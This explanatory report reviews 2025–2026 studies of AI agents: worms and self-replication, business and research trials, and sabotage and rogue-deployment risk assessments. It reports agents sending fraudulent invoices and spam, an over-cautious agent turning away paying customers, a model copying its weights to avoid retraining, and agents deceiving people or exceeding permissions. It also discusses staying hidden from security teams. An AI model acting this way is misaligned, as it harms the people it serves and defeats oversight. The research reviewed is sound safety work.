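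The researchers built 300 servers around 30 publicly known flaws. Each server ran one vulnerable program alongside one or three safe ones, so the agent had to find out which programs were running and which one to attack. Across 19 models, success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%.

This required some exploration, but not much. No server had more than four programs to investigate, and the flaws were in open-source software that a model's training data could have covered. When the leading models failed, the main causes were inadequate tools and poor use of them, not faulty reasoning. An agent also needed to control only one server to succeed, and Luo and colleagues did not ask it to copy itself or move to other machines.

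*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Toronto, tested an AI-driven worm in a simulated company network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. The worm used an openly available model from 2025 that runs on one GPU. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, each time letting the worm operate for seven days without human help. On average, it took over 23.1 machines per run and copied itself to 20.4.

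The agent correctly identified the target's weakness in 82% of individual attempts and gained full control in 44%. Once it had control, it copied itself in 88% of cases.

The network contained two kinds of weakness, which helps to separate exploration from recall. Some machines had flaws listed in public databases, which an agent can look up once it knows the software and its version. Others had weaknesses such as careless configuration, which differ on every machine and aren't covered by published instructions. The agent had to find these by collecting several clues, guessing what was wrong and testing the guess. It identified 80% of the listed flaws and 83% of the unlisted ones, so it wasn't just matching version numbers to a list.

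The agent was worse at acting on what it found. In about two thirds of its failures to gain control of a machine, it chose a suitable method but wrote faulty code. Another quarter look more like failures of exploration, because the agent had identified the kind of weakness but couldn't find the part of the machine that had it. It had particular trouble with unfamiliar web applications, where it often hallucinated pages and wasted steps trying to use them.

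Three additional machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This shows that an attacker's model doesn't need to have learned about a flaw in training to exploit it. The result is weaker evidence of exploration, because the harness looked up published information about the flaws and gave it to the model. For two of the three machines, one document with public instructions was enough.

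The harness also recorded passwords and other discoveries to keep them available to the model, noted obstacles such as a machine having no internet access, and detected when repeated failures meant that the agent should give up on a method. Ordinary software thus supplied much of the agent's ability to change strategy after failure. The agent also made many errors when it tried to install itself unaided, so the researchers gave it ready-made installation tools. On several occasions, however, the agent rewrote its own code after a failed attempt.

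Repeated attempts made up for many failures, because when one copy of the worm could not break into a machine, another copy tried later. If attempts were independent, a 44% success rate would give an 82% chance of at least one success in three tries. But after a week the worm had taken over only 70% of the network, even though the difficult machines had received many attempts. The failures must have been concentrated on certain machines, as we would expect if the agent lacked some knowledge or skill needed to break into them.

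### What the agents had to discover

None of the agents in these five tests had to come up with a final aim. The tests differ in how much planning people had done in advance and how much the agent had to find out.

| Test | Who set the goals | How unfamiliar the environment was | Cost of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals, 2023 | Testers set the goal; the agent chose the steps | Ordinary websites and Linux machines | Wasted steps; overseers checked risky actions |
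| RepliBench, 2025 | Testers set the goals and divided replication into separate tasks | Mostly simulated versions of well-known services | None; ten tries counted as one result |
| Palisade, May 2026 | The prompt gave the goal and the main steps | A new web application with a common type of flaw; target named | None; no defenders |
| Fudan, June 2026 | Testers set the goal; the agent chose the steps | Unknown server with two or four programs, one with a public flaw | Time; no decoys or active defenses |
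| Toronto worm, June 2026 | Designers set the goal and the phases of an attack | Unknown network of 33 machines, some with unlisted weaknesses | Time; another copy could try again |

All five environments were new examples of familiar kinds of system. This helps explain how Opus 4.6 could complete Palisade's task four times out of five, even though it scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games in March.

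The worm's success with unlisted weaknesses is the best evidence here that agents can explore a realistic system well enough to do harm. RepliBench's server rentals are the weakest evidence, because an agent could complete them almost entirely from memory. Palisade's and Fudan's tests fall in between. The agent had to gather information about its target, but it had few possibilities to consider and needed only common knowledge to recognize the right one.

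Failure had few consequences in all five tests, which makes poor explorers look more capable than they are. The worm's figures give a rough estimate of the size of this effect. Taking over 23 machines at a success rate of 44% implies about 29 failed attempts in each run. If each failure had a 5% chance of raising an alarm, the worm would have had about a 23% chance of taking over that many machines unnoticed.

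An alarm would not necessarily have stopped the worm. Guan and colleagues point out that after defenders clean some of the machines, surviving copies can carry on and reinfect them. But the worm needed about five days to reach half the network, because every target required hundreds of calls to the language model, so defenders who noticed the first few infections would have had days to respond. A traditional worm with a fixed method of attack spreads much faster.

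### Weak targets and instructed agents

Sceptics doubt these results would carry over to real networks. Palisade's servers each had one simple flaw, had no defensive software, and stored login details where a real company rarely would. Every machine in the Toronto network had at least one weakness, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, warned in Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm* (2026) against confusing success in a laboratory with what happens in operation.

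This objection is partly about exploration. When every machine is vulnerable, an agent can pick its target at random. On a well-maintained network, perhaps one machine in fifty has a usable weakness, and the agent would have to examine many others to find it. Decoys would lengthen the search, and dividing the network into sections would hide most machines from the agent. Other defenses have little to do with exploration. If a company has fixed a flaw, an agent can't use it to break in, however well it understands the machine.

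The Toronto researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the worm could find rare targets in a hardened network or survive active monitoring. They also gave it no means of hiding, so it was easy to recognize from the regular signals between its copies and the same passwords tried on one machine after another. The lack of defenders made the test too easy, but the worm was also weaker than it might have been, since a criminal could instruct a similar agent to be more careful.

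The sceptics also stress that people told the agents what to do. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, described Palisade's system as "a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer of a consultancy, worried more about criminals using agents for familiar kinds of attack than about AI systems spreading on their own initiative.

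Their point is about motivation, not exploration, so the success rates don't estimate how often agents would replicate without being told to. According to Palisade, UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to the end of 2025.

In other experiments, models have tried to copy themselves without being told to, but only in special circumstances. Palisade cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computer cluster and came under operational pressure. Copying itself could help such an agent do its job, so this looks like sub-goal formation. In a 2024 experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues further trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When they gave it the opportunity, it copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials,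 compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Its reason for doing so came from the situation the experimenters had created, not from an assigned task.

### The hardware objection

Unlike a traditional worm, a large language model takes up hundreds of gigabytes and needs expensive GPUs. Watkins told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate because it needs so much computing power. Moving a large model's files across a company's network would probably also attract attention, as would a GPU suddenly running at full load.

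The objection is strong for the largest models. An agent built on one would first have to steal its own weights, then find a group of powerful machines that nobody was watching closely. Skill at exploration would not reduce the size of the weights or the memory needed to run them.

It is much weaker against smaller models. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one GPU that rents for $1–2 an hour, yet it matched GPT-5.4 in Palisade's test and did far better than Claude Opus 4, which had been among the best models a year earlier. Large transfers may also go unnoticed, at least in companies that work with AI and move models between machines every day. Palisade found no fixed pattern to look for, because its agents transferred the files in several ways. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the security company Mandiant put the median time for a business to detect an intrusion at ten days.

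The Toronto worm avoided much of the problem by sharing hardware. Only five of the 33 machines in its network were meant to have GPUs. Copies on the other machines sent their questions to a model running elsewhere, so they needed little computing power of their own. In the main experiment, the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of GPUs so that they could run several networks at once. In a separate test, the worm installed and started its own model on a newly captured GPU machine in 69% of 32 attempts.

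A worm could also use stolen access to a commercial model instead of running a local one. The researchers chose not to let their worm try this. Such a worm would have the abilities of a leading model and need almost no hardware, but the company running the model could cut off its access.

A model probably still has to be above a certain size to manage replication by itself. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could write the code for their own replication. Several flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, one of which was Qwen3.6-27B. None of the 18 compressed models that the researchers ran on their own computers succeeded. In November 2026, then, models that fit easily on ordinary machines could not yet write this code, although people could still write it for them, as the Toronto team largely did.

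Hardware requirements make exploration more important because few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs, and only some of these are vulnerable. Palisade thinks finding them is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory, but it did not test whether an agent could do it. Weak exploration could considerably slow an agent that has to scan many machines, judge from limited information which are worth attacking, and avoid attracting attention.

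An agent with money could skip this search and rent a server, as long as it got past any identity check or a criminal gave it a working account.

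## Agents running businesses and research projects

An agent that rents its own servers needs an income. In most tests of replication, people supplied the money or the accounts and set tasks with a known solution. Businesses and research projects are more open-ended, because nobody knows in advance which product customers will buy or which experiment will settle a research question. A person still supplies the final aim, such as making a profit, but the agent has to choose nearly every step towards it and decide when to abandon one. These projects therefore test sub-goal formation more directly than games or hacking tasks do.

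### A simulated vending machine

The company Andon Labs studies agents by letting them run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2* simulation, an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It looks for wholesalers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, others go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time.

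Over five runs, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and GPT-5.6 Sol with $9,619. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,018, or 16 times its starting money, although it scored only 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games. The two results are compatible because Opus 4.6 had been trained on a lot of text about retailing, the prompt specified what to sell and how Andon Labs would judge it, and the harness provided notes and reminders.

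According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by negotiating persistently or switching suppliers. Looking for a new supplier is a form of exploration, but an easy one, because an email costs nothing and a bad quote does no lasting harm. Unlike most new businesses, the models in the simulation also don't have to find customers, because people already walk past the machine.

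### Shops with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first version, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. Employees talked it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius, the agent running the business, used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was a prompt that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claudius could also see what it had paid for each item. Adding an AI manager helped less. The manager cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved requests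 for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

The remaining failures had little to do with exploration. Claudius nearly agreed to fix a price for onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. It offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also accepted, without evidence, one employee's account of how a whole department had voted. Anthropic suspects that many such mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions as a friend who wants to be nice would.

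Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) judged the company's own agents "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves", although they used tools well and handled smaller tasks. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent based on Google's Gemini $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm, where people prepared and served the food. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the agent set up electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained permits for outdoor seating.

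By mid-May, the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. The agent had bought 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and on some days it ordered the bread too late. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, because the agent forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of it. A lack of memory had also lowered scores on ARC-AGI-3. Some of the spending went on set-up, so one month's figures aren't enough to tell whether the café could have become profitable.

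### Finding customers from nothing

Agents have done worse when they had to find their own customers. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the model had 24 hours and $350 to expand an existing iPhone app. It made useful changes to the code but spent much of the day looking for a way to reach potential users. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned nothing.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes a larger trial. Seven models each got $300, a computer and a bank account, and were prompted to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Their only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself, and the seven businesses attracted 11 genuine visitors in total. The agents spent only $360 of their combined $2,100, so a shortage of money wasn't the obstacle. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the trial, one of them for more than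 40 hours straight.

On 30 November, Andon Labs started a trial in which three newer models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each devised and ran five businesses. *Make Me a Million-Bench* (Andon Labs) lists the results, and *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the businesses operated. The agents received $1,000 for each business, along with a bank account, a payment system, web hosting and email. They had to deliver within 24 hours, sell something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot, and send no unsolicited messages to strangers. After 77 hours, every business had lost money.

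| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra lost the least because it was the least active. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service, and asked for human help 21 times although the rules allowed none. It also interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers.

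Fable found products that people wanted, such as energy-code reports for builders and funeral programs printed the same day, but its advertising cost more than it earned. It turned 1.7% of clicks into sales, while businesses run by people typically manage about 4%. At 4%, with the same prices and no extra delivery costs, Fable's five businesses would together have had revenue of about $1,640 in that time against costs of about $1,710, still a small loss.

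The trial was also too short for much learning. Fable's sales imply about 650 clicks across all five businesses. An agent needs roughly 400 clicks on each of two advertisements before the expected difference between a 4% and a 1.7% conversion rate is twice its standard error. A better explorer with the same budget would have had the same problem. The results show that the models couldn't make a quick profit, but they are weak evidence about what an agent could do in a year. The trial also had no human entrepreneurs for comparison, and the reported losses exclude the cost of running the models.

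### Two research questions without a published answer

Agents have had more time in research projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the answer. The researchers who wrote the paper, and have already spent months on the problem, then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

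The two papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, separate credits for GPUs, and access to the web. It could send drafts to several AI reviewers. People intervened to fix a software bug, extend the original deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing.

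The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the trial, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they scored the finished papers 2 ("Reject") and 1 ("Strong Reject") out of 6.

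Kirgis and colleagues identified five failure modes: poor judgment about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to problems, ineffective backtracking, poor awareness of resources, and instruction drift. Only some of these are weaknesses at exploration or goal-setting.

*Ineffective backtracking* is mainly a failure of exploration. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five because the first of its three methods produced some positive results. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, each after small experiments. It then argued that no detector of the intended kind could work, although it still had 110 hours left. Both agents reran experiments and corrected details, but neither started again with a different approach.

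Kirgis and colleagues had tried to prevent this. They told the agents not to start writing for 48 hours unless a second agent judged the exploration sufficient. The harness also let an agent launch helpers that had no information about the failed approaches, but the agents rarely used them to start over. More time by itself would probably not have changed the outcome.

*Poor judgment about publishable research* is closer to a failure of goal inference. The agents knew that they had to produce a paper worthy of NeurIPS and had its review form, but they failed to work out what evidence such a paper would need. They relied on small datasets that were hand-picked or synthetic. Kirgis and colleagues report a similar failure in the AI Village, a project in which agents pursue open-ended goals. Poor choice of data was a main reason its agents failed when they tried to train a model further. The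 same sort of judgment would matter to an agent planning sabotage, and METR has examined strategic judgment in agents inside AI companies.

*Uncreative responses* are failures to form sub-goals. After criticism, an agent needed a new intermediate aim, such as a stronger test of the same idea. Instead, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. They had the information they needed, since the AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agent's own review process never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. But the reviews listed the fatal objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

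The other two failure modes have different causes. Agents with *poor awareness of resources* each spent less than half of their $3,000. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents trained on human writing misjudge how much they can do in an hour. Agents also showed *instruction drift*, acknowledging rules about exploration time and paper length early on and later breaking them. Kirgis and colleagues blame this partly on information lost when the harness summarized a long conversation. Both problems can look like weak exploration. For example, an agent that forgets an instruction to keep exploring will stop too early.

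The harness could have caused some of these failures. An expert quoted in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature news report, thought a harness with tighter constraints would solve some of the problems. To check whether the harness was responsible, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Sol improved by finding a realistic dataset, but it reproduced nearly all the failures. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little to test the most promising one on a larger scale.

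The study is also limited because it covers only two research questions and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. The core team acknowledges that some of its members were already known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly. The models are no longer the best available, and by December 2026 Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra might do better.

### When an agent can check its own success

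In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI performance on open-ended tasks and on verifiable ones, where a program or a simple test can show whether the agent succeeded. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that most evaluations of AI research measure only verifiable tasks. Their main evidence is the shadow evaluations, which all three helped to write up. Two failed projects and a rerun in one summer are enough to show that a gap existed, but not that it is growing.

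AI mathematics in 2026 supports part of their view. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it announced two results about the gaps between prime numbers. An agent can't recall the proof of a new result from its training data, so the lack of a known answer doesn't by itself stop agents. But the steps of a proof can be checked, so an agent can make thousands of attempts and easily discard the faulty ones. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no comparable test for whether a research direction was promising.

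Agents also spend money well when they have a score to improve. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes FrontierML, a set of 21 machine-learning tasks in which agents get $10, $50 or $200 to buy data and computing power. They choose their own methods and are scored on how well the resulting model performs. Stronger agents reliably did better with more money. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, agents either left most of their budget unspent or used it up too early.

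Agents can still fail when they have a measurable score to improve, though. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. Results on shorter tasks are mixed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites OpenAI figures from November in which agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

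The business agents failed even though profit is also an exact measure. They could check their bank balance at any moment, but it couldn't show which of their choices had put customers off. Agents seem to do best when feedback is quick, easy to get and specific enough to show what to change.

Many steps towards a dangerous outcome provide this kind of feedback. An agent can check whether a stolen password works or whether a copied model answers questions. Progress on verifiable tasks should therefore carry over to breaking into computers and installing copies. Staying hidden for months is more like an open-ended project, because an agent often gets no sign that a security team has noticed it. By the time an account is closed, it may be too late to find out which action gave the agent away. Poor judgment and committing too early to one plan would be serious handicaps there.

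### Honest and dishonest ways to get resources

The business trials suggest that AI agents could not yet fund much replication through honest trade. GPT-6 Astra's profit in the simulated vending business was about $41 a day. The GPU that ran Palisade's smaller self-replicating model costs $1–2 an hour, or $24–48 a day. Even if Astra made the same profit in the real world, it would earn roughly enough to rent one such GPU, before paying its own running costs, which can be large. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, running the seven models cost about $2,800 over three days, or $400 per agent, and none of them earned anything from a customer.

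ARC Evals' definition of replication counts income from crime as well as from work, and some agents in that trial drifted towards dishonest methods. Qwen 3.8 was selling audits of computer code. When email companies limited or blocked its messages, it used the payment company Stripe to email strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered. It briefly considered whether this was too aggressive, then decided it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5 used the same method on a smaller scale, after repeatedly sending advertisements to job seekers whose addresses it had collected from a public forum.

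These agents formed sub-goals in response to an obstacle. They failed to find willing customers but found a way around a limit on sending email, which required much less understanding of what people wanted to buy. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and canceled the invoices, so the trial doesn't show how much money the method would have made. If two of the 50 recipients had paid the average Qwen invoice of $247, Qwen would have taken in more than its entire starting budget. But Bottleneck Labs discovered the problem because recipients complained about the spam, so although careless fraud may earn more than an honest business, it may also end sooner.

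Some of the poor business results came from restraint as much as from lack of skill. In the 15-business trial, Fable refused to enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form, while Neon twice made one up. Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service. A developer can't assume that a model would be equally cautious under different instructions, or that a criminal would choose a cautious model. The ban on unsolicited messages also ruled out the method that Qwen and Grok had abused.

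Theft requires different skills from trade. A thief doesn't have to persuade or satisfy customers, or recover the cost of advertising. The Toronto worm obtained GPUs in its simulated network without doing any of this, although a real thief would have to deal with fraud checks and security teams.

An agent that already works inside a company may not need any income. If its job includes starting experiments on the company's GPUs, it could run an unauthorized one under the same account, and the company would pay the bill.

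## Assessments of sabotage and rogue deployment inside AI companies

An agent inside an AI company doesn't have to find GPU time, and it may also have a login, the codebase and its documentation, and researchers who answer its questions. It may not need a copy of its own weights, because it can call the model through the company's internal service, as it does in its ordinary work. An agent loose on the internet would have to find a substitute for each of these.

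The permissions that make an agent useful in research, such as editing code, running experiments and messaging researchers, can also give it the opportunity to interfere. Anthropic makes this point in describing an experiment on covert sabotage, in which a model secretly changes the work it is doing, set in a fictional alignment project at an AI company. Several models made unauthorized changes but disclosed them.

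The access an agent gets through its job helps poor explorers proportionally more than good ones. In the earlier example of replication in four stages, an agent with a 17% chance at each stage finished less than once in a thousand runs, while an agent with an 83% chance finished nearly half the time. If their jobs have already taken both agents through three of the stages, their chances of finishing rise to 17% and 83%. The stronger agent is then about five times as likely to finish as the weaker one, down from more than five hundred times.

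But access tells an agent much less about how the people around it would react to a strange result.

### METR's pilot assessment

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment. It published the results in May as its *Frontier Risk Report*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the raw reasoning they write before answering. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored agents and how fast their models were improving. They decided which of this information METR could publish, but they had no right to approve the report.

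METR sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards). Exploration and sub-goal formation are part of an agent's means. Final goals that an agent came up with itself would give it a motive, but so would pressure to finish a difficult task. Evidence that agents don't come up with their own final goals therefore doesn't settle what they could do or whether they have another motive.

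METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. Its *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The misbehavior METR saw thus mostly served goals that people had assigned.

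This finding counts against the view that dangerous autonomy strictly requires skill at unfamiliar games. METR's assessment ended in the same month that the leading public models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The comparison isn't exact, because the companies' internal models may have been better than their public ones, and the official harness for the games made models look weaker than they were. METR was also judging what agents could plausibly do, which is weaker evidence than an observed rogue deployment. Even so, METR apparently didn't conclude from very low game scores that a small rogue deployment was beyond the agents' abilities, if it considered such scores at all.

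The assessment depended on the companies' cooperation. Any company could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, until it approved its information for publication. METR removed some supporting details at the companies' request. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and says that the redactions it didn't mention explicitly were not important to them. If these conditions biased the report, they probably did so in the companies' favor, which is more reason to doubt the reassuring part of the conclusion than the alarming part.

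### Strong on checkable work, weak on judgment

METR assessed the agents' abilities using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws and making code run faster. They performed much worse when a challenge required strategic judgment, stealth or modeling an adversary.

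Poor exploration doesn't fully explain this weakness. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR developed with the research group Epoch, an agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. Agents can complete some of these tasks that would take people weeks. The task seems to require some exploration, because the agent has to work out from other evidence what the program does. But the agent has a clear standard to meet, since its program is wrong whenever its results differ from the original's.

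*Strategic judgment* overlaps most with goal-setting. In June, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, although it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize.

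When an agent told to do good research chooses how to measure its success, it is forming a kind of sub-goal. Misinterpreting an instruction is closer to a failure of goal inference. An agent may prioritize the wrong information because it explored poorly, but it can also gather everything it needs and then misjudge what matters, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did with their reviewers' criticisms.

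*Modeling an adversary* is harder to fit into the picture of exploration that the games provide. In a game with fixed rules, an agent that presses a key learns what the key does, and the rules stay the same. Inside a company, part of the environment is what other people believe about the agent. The state can be written as

$$s_t = (x_t, b_t),$$

where $x_t$ describes the computers and files and $b_t$ describes what the security team suspects. The agent can inspect much of $x_t$ but sees almost nothing of $b_t$, and any action may change both. If it tries to open a restricted folder, it learns whether it has permission, but it may also give the team a reason to look into what it is doing.

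An agent that explores games well could therefore do badly here by exploring too much. It would need to predict how a person would interpret each action, and sometimes to leave a question unanswered because investigating it would be too risky. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this, because its games have no security team that might become suspicious of the agent.

*Stealth* also depends on knowing what people would consider normal, and an agent could learn some of this by reading past work. It would then have to make all its actions look normal, perhaps for weeks. Even an agent that explored perfectly could make a mistake while doing this.

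METR's three areas of weakness thus include some poor sub-goal formation and perhaps some poor exploration, but also difficulty reasoning about other minds, which neither term covers well. Its findings don't show how much each contributed to the agents' failures. Evaluators could learn more by telling agents in advance how their opponents would respond. If the agents still failed, the cause would be judgment or execution rather than missing information.

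Poor judgment seems to have persisted in later models. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. But the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Anthropic found this in an exercise where teams used the model for scientific work, including the design of viruses that infect bacteria. The model overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work and judged poorly which technical details mattered. Biology is very different from sabotage, but the second fault closely resembles what METR saw in Mythos 5.

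### Anthropic's assessment of its own models

Anthropic has published such assessments since 2025, when it examined the risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models up to 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic used internally.

Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Four could happen during an agent's normal work: it could hold back effort across safety research in general, undermine a particular safety project, plant a backdoor in code to help a later model, or poison a later model's training data. The other four are a persistent rogue deployment inside the company, a model that copies itself outside the company and operates independently, interference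 with research at other AI developers, and interference with decisions in major governments.

Forms of sabotage and rogue deployment differ greatly in how much an agent would have to discover. An agent that already prepares the training data would have to discover almost nothing, while one running outside the company would have to discover a great deal.

Anthropic's main claim about its models' capacity for sabotage is that they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". According to Mowshowitz, the evidence comes from tests in which models did badly at reasoning without writing the reasoning down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and acting selectively. These are all concealment skills, and a model could be bad at them and still excellent at exploring a network or setting sub-goals. The rest of Anthropic's argument is mostly about whether its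 models are misaligned and whether safeguards would reduce the harm, and weakness at exploration plays no obvious part in its main claims.

The models' performance at ordinary research suggests such a weakness would offer little protection. On a set of Anthropic's real research tasks, Model 2 succeeded 62.8% of the time, the earlier Mythos Preview 54.8%, and Mythos 5 50.3%. 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the success rate of Anthropic's own researchers as 85%. It also reports that Claude had written the vast majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase. Anthropic said its models had not replaced its researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones.

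An agent doesn't need to match a senior researcher to know a safety test's threshold. The gap between 62.8% and 85% may matter more for sabotage that has to survive expert review, since a change that doesn't work as ordinary research code is likely to attract attention.

Anthropic acknowledges that its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than it thinks. The first possibility is serious because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if its models could conceal their actions well.

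Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic focuses on harm that a model intends. An agent pursuing an ordinary goal can cause harm incidentally, and he argues that this describes most of what happened at OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Such an agent may not try to hide anything, so evidence that models are bad at concealment does little to rule out this kind of harm, although poor concealment should make the harm easier to notice.

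### What the risk ratings leave out

In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic thought its separate claims would support "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. The change therefore doesn't show that its models had become better at sabotage.

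Earlier ratings also depended on more than tests of ability. Reviewing Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is useful evidence of how a model behaves in the situations its users put it in, but weaker evidence of what it could do if it had a reason to sabotage something.

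When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April, it again rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models. By November, the rating for misalignment, which included Mythos 5.2, was still "low". Each rating combines a model's capabilities and inclinations with how well the safeguards work. A company could therefore give a much more capable model the same rating as an earlier one if the safeguards had also improved.

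### What outside reviewers could check

METR reviewed Anthropic's August assessment in two parts, with very different access for each. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the part on sabotage and rogue deployment. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. A review on these terms can find gaps in an argument, but it can't independently establish that Mythos 5 or Model 2 is bad at concealment, because the reviewers ran no tests of their own.

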